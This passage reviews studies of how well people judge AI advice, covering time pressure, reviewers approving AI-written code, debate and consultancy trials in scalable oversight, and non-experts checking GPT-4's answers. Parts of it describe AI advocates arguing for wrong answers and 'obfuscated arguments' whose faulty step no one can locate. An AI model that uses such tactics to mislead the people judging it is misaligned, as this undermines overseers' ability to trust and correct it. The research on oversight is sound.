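People have some reason to rely more on advice when they are hurried. Without the AI, participants' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown. If the AI's errors were independent of theirs and about as large as theirs were without the countdown, the best weight to put on its estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, similar to the change Rosbach and colleagues observed. With the AI's help, participants' average error under the countdown was 12.2 points, lower than the 13.6 points they averaged alone with no time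 limit.

The results look worse when judged by the decision that such estimates serve. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that line. Participants followed the AI across the line 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38, or 7% of all 560 judgements. They abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in each condition. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, the difference could well be due to chance.

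*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested laypeople who used AI advice to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. It measured how often they switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Time pressure reduced both, along with overall accuracy. The paper attributes this to stress that made people rely more on the AI. But greater reliance alone should have increased the number of switches to correct answers, so the participants must also have become worse at telling good advice from bad. That is a more serious loss, because an evaluator adds accuracy only by making this distinction.

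Time pressure seems to increase reliance in some tasks but not others. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. But Rosbach and colleagues mention earlier work in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to replace their first decision with the AI's. It takes time to consider advice, so someone in a great hurry may stay with a first impression.

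People who choose to slow down do not always become more critical. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but used the advice less well overall. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly found that people deliberated longer when more was at stake, and tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong.

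### Code review at twice the volume

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. Programmers who review each other's work are in the same position. At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague is supposed to read it before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer could in principle check everything but rarely has the time.

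*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The whole company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

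The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share because total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

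Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found no problems, so the figures do not prove that they became careless. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But that interval includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

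Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests typically differed by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate was below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators. Their rate was already lower than that of others before coding agents came into use, at about 50%, so AI cannot account for the whole difference.

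### What reverts can and cannot reveal

At the company that He and colleagues studied, quality did not visibly fall with less human review. Reverts, which undo changes that cause trouble, declined slightly as a share of pull requests as output doubled. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the following two weeks than a new feature.

It would be convenient to treat a change that nobody reverts as correct, but reverts are a weak answer key. A faulty change ends in a revert only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The share of changes that developers revert is therefore roughly

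share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that lead to a revert

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, developers notice 40% of the faults, and they revert half of the changes in which they notice one. They will revert 2% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% and the share of faults noticed halves to 20%, they will still revert 2%. The share noticed could plausibly fall like this when fewer people read the code, because readers find some of the faults.

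Developers may also repair a large change instead of reverting it, especially once other work depends on it. AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They add that counting reverts misses many defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code, and that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safe changes. They treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slower one.

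More favourable explanations for the stable revert rate are also possible. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or the comments that human reviewers used to write may have prevented few serious faults. To test these explanations, the company could ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of silently approved changes with no time limit and count the faults that nobody had noticed.

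## Judges of debates about a text they have not read

Researchers have studied judges who cannot check an answer, however long they take, by asking people about a story while keeping most of it from them. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of them correct. Advocates who have read the story argue for an answer and quote from the text. The experimenters know which answer is correct because people who read the whole story without a time limit agreed on it.

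In a *debate*, two advocates argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments. In a *consultancy*, the judge hears from only one advocate, the consultant. The experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, without telling the judge which.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, honest advocates will tend to win, and AI systems trained by debating will learn to tell the truth. The judge is much like Goldman's novice with two experts, but knows that one advocate is defending the correct answer.

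### Short debates that did not help

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The judges were 194 online workers who could see the story for 90 seconds, long enough to search it but not to read it. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They did not state their confidence.

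Judges did better when they saw short extracts the writers had picked, but adding the arguments did not help. On about half the questions, they were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with extracts, and 72% with extracts and arguments. In trials with other judges, time limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave almost the same results. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

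The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong ones. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers chose the 16 most accurate of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, again with the story on screen. Judges answered on a seven-point slider, where the midpoint meant abstaining, and after each question they saw the bonus they had earned.

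At first, a fully confident answer earned a judge 60 cents if right and cost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said they avoided abstaining because they did not want to seem indecisive. The researchers then changed the amounts to a gain of 45 cents, a loss of 55 cents and 20 cents for abstaining. A judge who was 70% sure could expect 24 cents from a fully confident answer under the first scheme but only 15 cents under the second, less than the 20 cents for abstaining.

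| Payment scheme | Material | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Extracts only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| First | Extracts and both rounds of arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Second | Extracts only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Second | Extracts and both rounds of arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either scheme. Under the first scheme, judges who read the arguments were wrong with high confidence somewhat more often, but this difference was not significant either.

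### Longer debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed judges only the parts of the story that the advocates quoted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advocates and judges. Judges could ask questions and continue the debate for as many rounds as they liked, and they learned the correct answer after every session.

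Judges stated a probability for each answer, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Like the Brier score, this rule is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Before the small penalty for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer a 50% chance scores −1, and one who gives it a 1% chance scores −6.6.

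The researchers also ran sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the advocate. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting judgements into 10-point bands of confidence.

| Advocates | Protocol | Sessions | Correct | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
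| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, a statistically significant difference. They were also better calibrated in debates. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident under every protocol. In human debates, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

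Overconfidence lowered the scores of judges in human consultancies so much that they would have done better to say 50% at the start and stop, which scores −1. Extra rounds account for only about 0.2 of the difference between their score and zero. Leaving those aside, a judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would have averaged −0.83. These judges averaged about −1.04 because their confident mistakes cancelled out everything they gained from being right fairly often.

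GPT-4 was too bad at deceiving judges to test the protocols properly. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a second copy rated most persuasive. The 21 judges each worked through 47 questions over four weeks, reading transcripts of up to 900 words, and made 953 judgements in all.

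These judges received outcome feedback only during a week of training on easier questions. The researchers withheld it afterwards to find out whether people could learn to judge on easy questions with known answers and then judge hard ones without an answer key.

Judges gave each answer a probability from 5% to 95%, in steps of five, and could not choose 50%. During training, they saw a score based on a proper scoring rule similar to the Brier score. Many misunderstood the score and thought they should always state the highest confidence allowed. The researchers then removed it, asked for well-calibrated probabilities and had each judge spend an hour or two on a calibration training game. Judges earned $35 an hour.

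Judges who had not read the text were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the answers. Their Brier scores were better in debates, where they were underconfident. In debates where they could not ask questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of these were right. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

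Higher accuracy alone can lower the Brier score, so the better scores do not prove that debate improved calibration. The hard-easy effect also predicts underconfidence when people get 88% of answers right, and the 95% limit prevented the most extreme overconfidence. The calibration errors that Michael and colleagues report are more direct evidence, but they come from fewer sessions.

### What an opponent adds

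In Koriat and colleagues' quiz experiments, people became better calibrated when they had to think of a reason why their answer might be wrong. A judge who has not read the story may be unable to think of one, but a debater can supply a passage that contradicts the other debater.

A judge can also learn from an opponent's failure to object. Suppose a judge is 50% confident in a claim, and an opponent would convincingly rebut 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the opponent doesn't rebut the claim, the judge should become 82% confident in it, because 90% of true claims go unrebutted, compared with 20% of false ones. In a consultancy, hearing no objection leaves the judge at 50%, because an honest consultant has no contrary evidence to show and a dishonest one hides it.

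The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgements and found that in 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of theirs.

The most common cause of error in debates was an honest advocate who argued badly. Poorly chosen quotations contributed to 67% of the mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest advocate failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistakes. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. More skilled advocates might prevent some of these errors, but they would also defend wrong answers better.

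### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate is less useful when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot show where. Michael and colleagues describe how Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 in debates about physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which neither side could confidently identify the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

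Suppose the dishonest advocate makes an argument with 20 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither advocate knows which. Each step is then 95% likely to be sound. Whichever step the honest advocate attacks, the dishonest advocate can reply that it is almost certainly correct, even though the conclusion does not follow. A judge who has seen many sound arguments of the same length cannot easily distinguish this argument from those.

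In the earlier example, if an opponent can rebut only 20% of false claims instead of 80%, a judge should be 53% confident in a claim that survives, not 82%. A judge who has learned from easier debates to trust unrebutted claims may still be 82% confident. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, perhaps because a short quotation could often settle the question. They hope that a judge who cannot decide between two persuasive sides will at least give a probability near 50%. This requires good calibration, but their own judges were overconfident when they felt most certain.

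These results are also limited as evidence about other subjects, because the debaters could quote from a text that settled the question. Many questions in science or law have no such text. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. They note that without this check, a dishonest advocate could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. An AI judge was less accurate when they removed the quotations from debates.

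### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who had strong opinions to overcome, unlike judges of questions about obscure science fiction. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. The advocates were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges gave an answer and their confidence in it before and after three rounds of discussion, which took about 11 minutes on average.

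Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in 448 debates but went from 61% to 60% in 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference was not statistically significant. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added claims about climate change and reported an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points.

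Judges were overconfident under both protocols, especially when they were more than 80% confident. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debates and 0.335 for consultancies. The debate score was only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence, and worse than the 0.21 that a judge who was right 70% of the time would get by always reporting 70%.

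In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people and a much stronger AI advocate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person judged only one case.

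In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose significantly, from 41% to 58%, while in consultancies it went from 51% to 49%. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest, because the debate group started 10 points lower and finished 9 points higher. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so that final difference could easily be due to chance.

More confident people were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, and those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. If we read their ratings as probabilities, the most confident group was still overconfident by at least 10 points.

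Judges were mostly underconfident in the debates about stories, where they got 84% to 88% of answers right, and overconfident in these harder debates. Adding an opponent may improve judges' calibration compared with a consultancy, but it does not seem to remove the hard-easy effect.

Combining several people's judgements improved accuracy more than discussion did. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, small groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion left individual accuracy unchanged at about 62%. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in story debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining up to six judgements per question. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so the gain may have come partly from averaging out the advocates' mistakes.

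Carro and colleagues' advocates knew more than the judges but had no hidden text. According to the same review of earlier work, when there is no hidden information, judges have not consistently done better with debate than on their own. That result is from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used language models in place of human judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which studied debates about code and logic, recommends checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also recommends checking whether the judge uses criticism to verify an answer or just trusts the critic.

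### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Critics can object that consultancy is too easy to beat, because an AI system in use may be right far more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues therefore call for comparisons with people who know the AI is usually right.

Michael and colleagues reply that assigning the consultant the wrong answer half of the time gives judges the same 50% starting point in consultancy as in debate. They also intend consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training AI systems to give answers that people rate highly. If people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training may reward an AI for sounding truthful. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer represents such an AI. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might be right more than half of the time.

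In Rahman and colleagues' study of consultancy, judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where the consultant was wrong. If these rates held for a more reliable consultant, consultancy would match the 70% accuracy of debate judges when the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and would be more accurate than debate when the consultant was right more often than that.

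Debate could still be better for catching errors. When the consultant was wrong, judges accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with about 30% in debates. But debate judges also rejected the correct answer about 30% of the time, while consultancy judges rejected it only 16% of the time when the consultant defended it. The better protocol therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

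A fairer comparison might also show the judge both sides without letting them answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this *double consultancy* and tested it with AI judges. In one-round sessions, debaters cannot reply to each other either, so the two formats look identical to the judge, and at first they produced equal accuracy. After training, models trained to win debates led judges to the right answer more often than models trained as consultants. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come from what advocates learn by facing an opponent, which experiments with untrained advocates cannot measure.

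Another option is *open consultancy*, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger for this arrangement. How often the AI defended a wrong answer would then depend on its own choices, and a judge who knew that rate could use it as a starting point.

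## Non-experts researching an AI answer that is usually right

Most people who use AI systems are in a situation similar to open consultancy, and they know that the AI's answers are usually right. Checking those answers improves accuracy only if it leads people to the right answer more often than always agreeing with the AI would.

### The sandwiching experiment of 2022

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing ways to supervise AI on tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only assess the results at the end. This design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

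Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using an existing answer key instead of the experts. Non-experts discussed four-choice questions with an AI assistant in a chat window. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each, which was not enough time to read the story.

| Questions | Person alone | AI alone, best result | Person with AI | Confidence, alone → with AI | Calibration error, alone → with AI |
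|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57% | 66% | 75% | 54% → 80% | 6 → 12 points |
| Stories | 49% | 67% | 77% | 38% → 75% | 17 → 7 points |

On both tasks, people using the AI did better than the AI alone or people alone. But on the exam questions, their confidence rose more than their accuracy, and their calibration error doubled. On the stories, their calibration improved because people had been badly underconfident without help.

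The results for each task come from only four people. The researchers recruited five per task but left out one from each group who scored far above the others without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories) and also beat the AI. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude them. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, excluding them made it harder to observe cases in which the AI did not help.

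### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts to find out how people had beaten the AI. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 4.52 conversational turns when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. The difference was larger in the researchers' replication with a stronger model, at 3.61 turns when right and 5.80 when wrong. In the original data, people did best on questions where they did not consult the assistant. This fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest.

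A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could have taken them. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 57% of four-choice questions right, as the participants did alone. Suppose this person accepts the assistant's answer to every question they cannot answer, and the assistant is right 57% of the time, as it was when the researchers simply asked it each question. The person will score

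0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what the participants scored with the assistant. The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, and that the assistant does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. Still, people could have reached 75% without catching a single mistake on a question they could not answer themselves.

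But with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same person will score 97%, only two points more than the assistant. If the questions are also harder, so that the person knows only 5% of the answers, the advantage falls to about a quarter of a point. They then accept 95% of the assistant's mistakes, because they never check its answer to a question unless they already know the answer.

The strategy cannot explain the results on the stories, since participants did not know the stories in advance. The number of turns was unrelated to accuracy on the stories. Participants often asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked for it in the text, so they were checking at least part of what it told them.

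### Questioning the AI without outside sources

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know almost nothing about for their own experiments. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, surgery and Lojban. Half of them first read an argument by the AI for each of the two answers, much like a one-round debate. These people were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the AI's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Only the group that didn't read the arguments scored significantly below the AI, but the experiment found no significant overall advantage from reading them.

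The arguments did make people trust the AI less. Readers' odds in favour of its answer roughly tripled during the exercise, while the odds of people who had not seen the arguments rose fivefold. People who had read both sides were also right more often when the AI was wrong, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

Questioning the AI gave people some information about whether it was right. Across both groups, the odds in favour of its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 cases where someone overcame a wrong answer, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from the AI's replies, or both.

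The researchers also tested whether an AI could learn to question another AI by imitating a participant. One person's transcripts raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on new questions from 75% to 84.9%, more than anyone else's. This person had long conversations that led the model to reconsider its answers, so the gain may have come from giving the model more steps to reason.

### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

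In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. They paid each freelancer at least $840 to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, with 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation.

Participants first stated a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually right, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI, they gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

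Half the participants also received six prioritized questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For the Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the two high-priority questions were about the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the answers.

Participants with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with GPT-4. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). This difference did not appear among the remaining 39, who received clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer.

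Recchia and colleagues report confidence as average log-odds, the logarithm of the odds a person gives to an answer. Their figures, converted back to probabilities, show that confidence in the correct answer changed roughly as follows.

| Stage | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing GPT-4's answer | 53% | 54% |
| After reading it | 63% | 64% |
| After online research | 79% | 76% |

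The research moved people further towards the correct answer than reading GPT-4's reply had. But GPT-4 was right three times in four, so people who simply came to trust it more would have shown a similar improvement, and the gain may not reflect successful checking.

It is possible to estimate how much trust grew in each case. Let R be the average rise in the log-odds of GPT-4's answer when it was right, and W the rise when it was wrong. Moving towards a wrong answer means moving away from the correct one, so in the group without guidance

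0.75R − 0.25W = 1.17

where 1.17 is the overall rise in the log-odds of the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues also found that R exceeded W by 0.72. Together, these figures give R ≈ 1.98 and W ≈ 1.26. The odds in favour of GPT-4's answer therefore rose about sevenfold when it was right and three and a half times when it was wrong.

Someone who started at 50% and moved by these amounts would end up 88% confident in a right answer and 78% confident in a wrong one, so participants retained some ability to tell the two apart. But even the 78% for wrong answers is higher than the 75% that GPT-4's overall record would justify. For the group with guidance, the same calculation gives 85% for right answers and 78% for wrong ones, so guidance reduced confidence in right answers without reducing it in wrong ones.

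Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose partly during the online research, when they were supposed to be checking those answers. This rise occurred in both groups, and even among participants who earned a bonus for being right.

### When finding nothing seems like confirmation

Participants' accounts help explain why. Many became more confident when their research turned up nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One person, who found nothing to dispute a wrong medical answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another could not settle a legal question and chose GPT-4's answer because AI is usually right. That was a sensible choice, but it gave the person no reason to be more confident than before the research.

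Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what you already believe. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Such support is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a wrong answer can contain many true claims. For example, a legal answer might state a rule and its exceptions correctly but then apply the wrong exception.

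The guidance was also poor. Domain experts examined the six suggestions for each of the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The share rose only to 55% among suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Each set contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants could not reliably tell which it was and might not have had time to pursue it.

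A person who looks for a flaw in an answer and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it. How much more confident should depend on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018) argues that high confidence requires an extensive search.

Suppose an evaluator is 75% confident in an answer, which is odds of 3 to 1. The evaluator finds a real flaw in a share d of wrong answers, and mistakenly thinks there is one in 5% of right answers. If the search finds nothing, the evaluator should multiply the odds by

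0.95 / (1 − d)

| Share of wrong answers in which the evaluator finds the flaw | Multiply odds by | Confidence after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 75% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 78% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 88% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 97% |

An evaluator who finds one flaw in five should become only about three percentage points more confident in an answer after finding no flaw, even if the search took 20 minutes. An evaluator who is no more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one should not become more confident at all.

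Becoming 88% confident after finding no flaw in an answer would make sense for someone who catches 60% of the wrong answers, but that person would have scored about 86% in the experiment. The participants scored about 74%. If they rejected 5% of GPT-4's right answers, they caught only about 11% of its wrong ones, and finding no flaw should have raised their confidence from 75% to 76%. If they rejected 10% of the right answers, they caught about 26% of the wrong ones, and their confidence should have risen to 78%.

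### Does searching usually increase belief?

People checking news stories can make a similar mistake. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments that compared Americans' judgments of recent articles with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. In all five, encouraging people to search online made them more likely to believe false or misleading articles.

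In one experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who first rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their rating to true, while only 5.8% of those who first rated it as true changed their rating to false. Another experiment compared people who searched with people who didn't. Searching raised belief in false articles by about 6 percentage points and belief in true ones by about 7, so it hardly improved people's ability to tell true from false.

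The search terms may explain part of this effect. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news source in the first ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Unreliable sources appeared in the results for 63% of searches containing that phrase, but for none of those containing "famine" without "engineered" before it.

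Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in false articles among people who saw unreliable results, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The results may not have caused this difference, since people chose their own search terms. Unreliable results are also only a partial explanation for the freelancers, because probably few websites promote false rules of Lojban. But the freelancers too may have taken their search terms from the answer they were checking, and so found pages about the rule GPT-4 had cited instead of the one it had missed.

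More encouragingly, *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021) found that online searches reduced false beliefs on average, whatever people's goal in searching, and did not find the expected confirmation bias. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* (2021), people with a negative prior belief who scored low on skill at finding health information viewed contradictory pages less often than people without such a belief, while those who scored high viewed them more often. Neither group changed its beliefs much. Searching can correct errors when good sources address the claim directly and people find them, which is less likely with a specialised legal or surgical question.

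### Research without the AI's verdict

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. The ten averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the answers, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers might have held back people who could find most of the answers by themselves. But the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so its best members may just have been unusually good at research.

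An AI's answer can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes 2026 experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI advice. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for accuracy barely helped. An AI that was usually right would reduce accuracy less, or even improve it. But when people stop saying "I don't know", they no longer show which of their answers need another check.

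Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether people would check facts better if they saw an AI's evidence without its conclusion. Non-experts used the web to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Across all 1,918 sentences, a separate fact-checking AI was 88% accurate, compared with 75% for the non-experts. On the 280 sentences where that AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the non-experts was right 71% of the time.

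The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checking AI's output on these difficult sentences. When people saw only its search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. They scored 64% on sentences the AI had misjudged, which was not significantly different from the 61.5% they scored without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but significantly reduced it when the AI was wrong.

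The most accurate combination used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and, elsewhere, the majority vote of people shown the AI's evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. So people improved on a source that was usually right, which the freelancers had failed to do. These people had several advantages over the freelancers: they worked only on answers the AI was unsure about, several people judged each sentence, and a sentence in a chatbot's reply is often easier to look up than the answer to a question about evidence law.

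In a later round, the AI's evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences. The pool of raters had gained practice by then, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate than they were without help. Help designed for beginners can therefore make practiced raters less accurate, and someone has to keep testing it against an answer key to detect this.

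### How far the results apply

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and two-choice questions. Their results do not rule out success with longer debates, expert evaluators or easier problems. Better guidance might also have helped, since GPT-4 often failed to identify what was worth checking. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was much less capable than the models of late 2026. A newer model might suggest better questions, but it might also make mistakes that non-experts find harder to spot.

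Recchia and colleagues also point out that evaluators may be biased even if nobody shows them the AI's answer. Someone testing whether a powerful system is safe can often guess that it will claim to be safe, and may already expect it to be right. They call this an *implicit consultancy effect*. Hiding the AI's answer, as Jain and colleagues did, would not prevent it, so Recchia and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on evaluators who already lean towards that answer.

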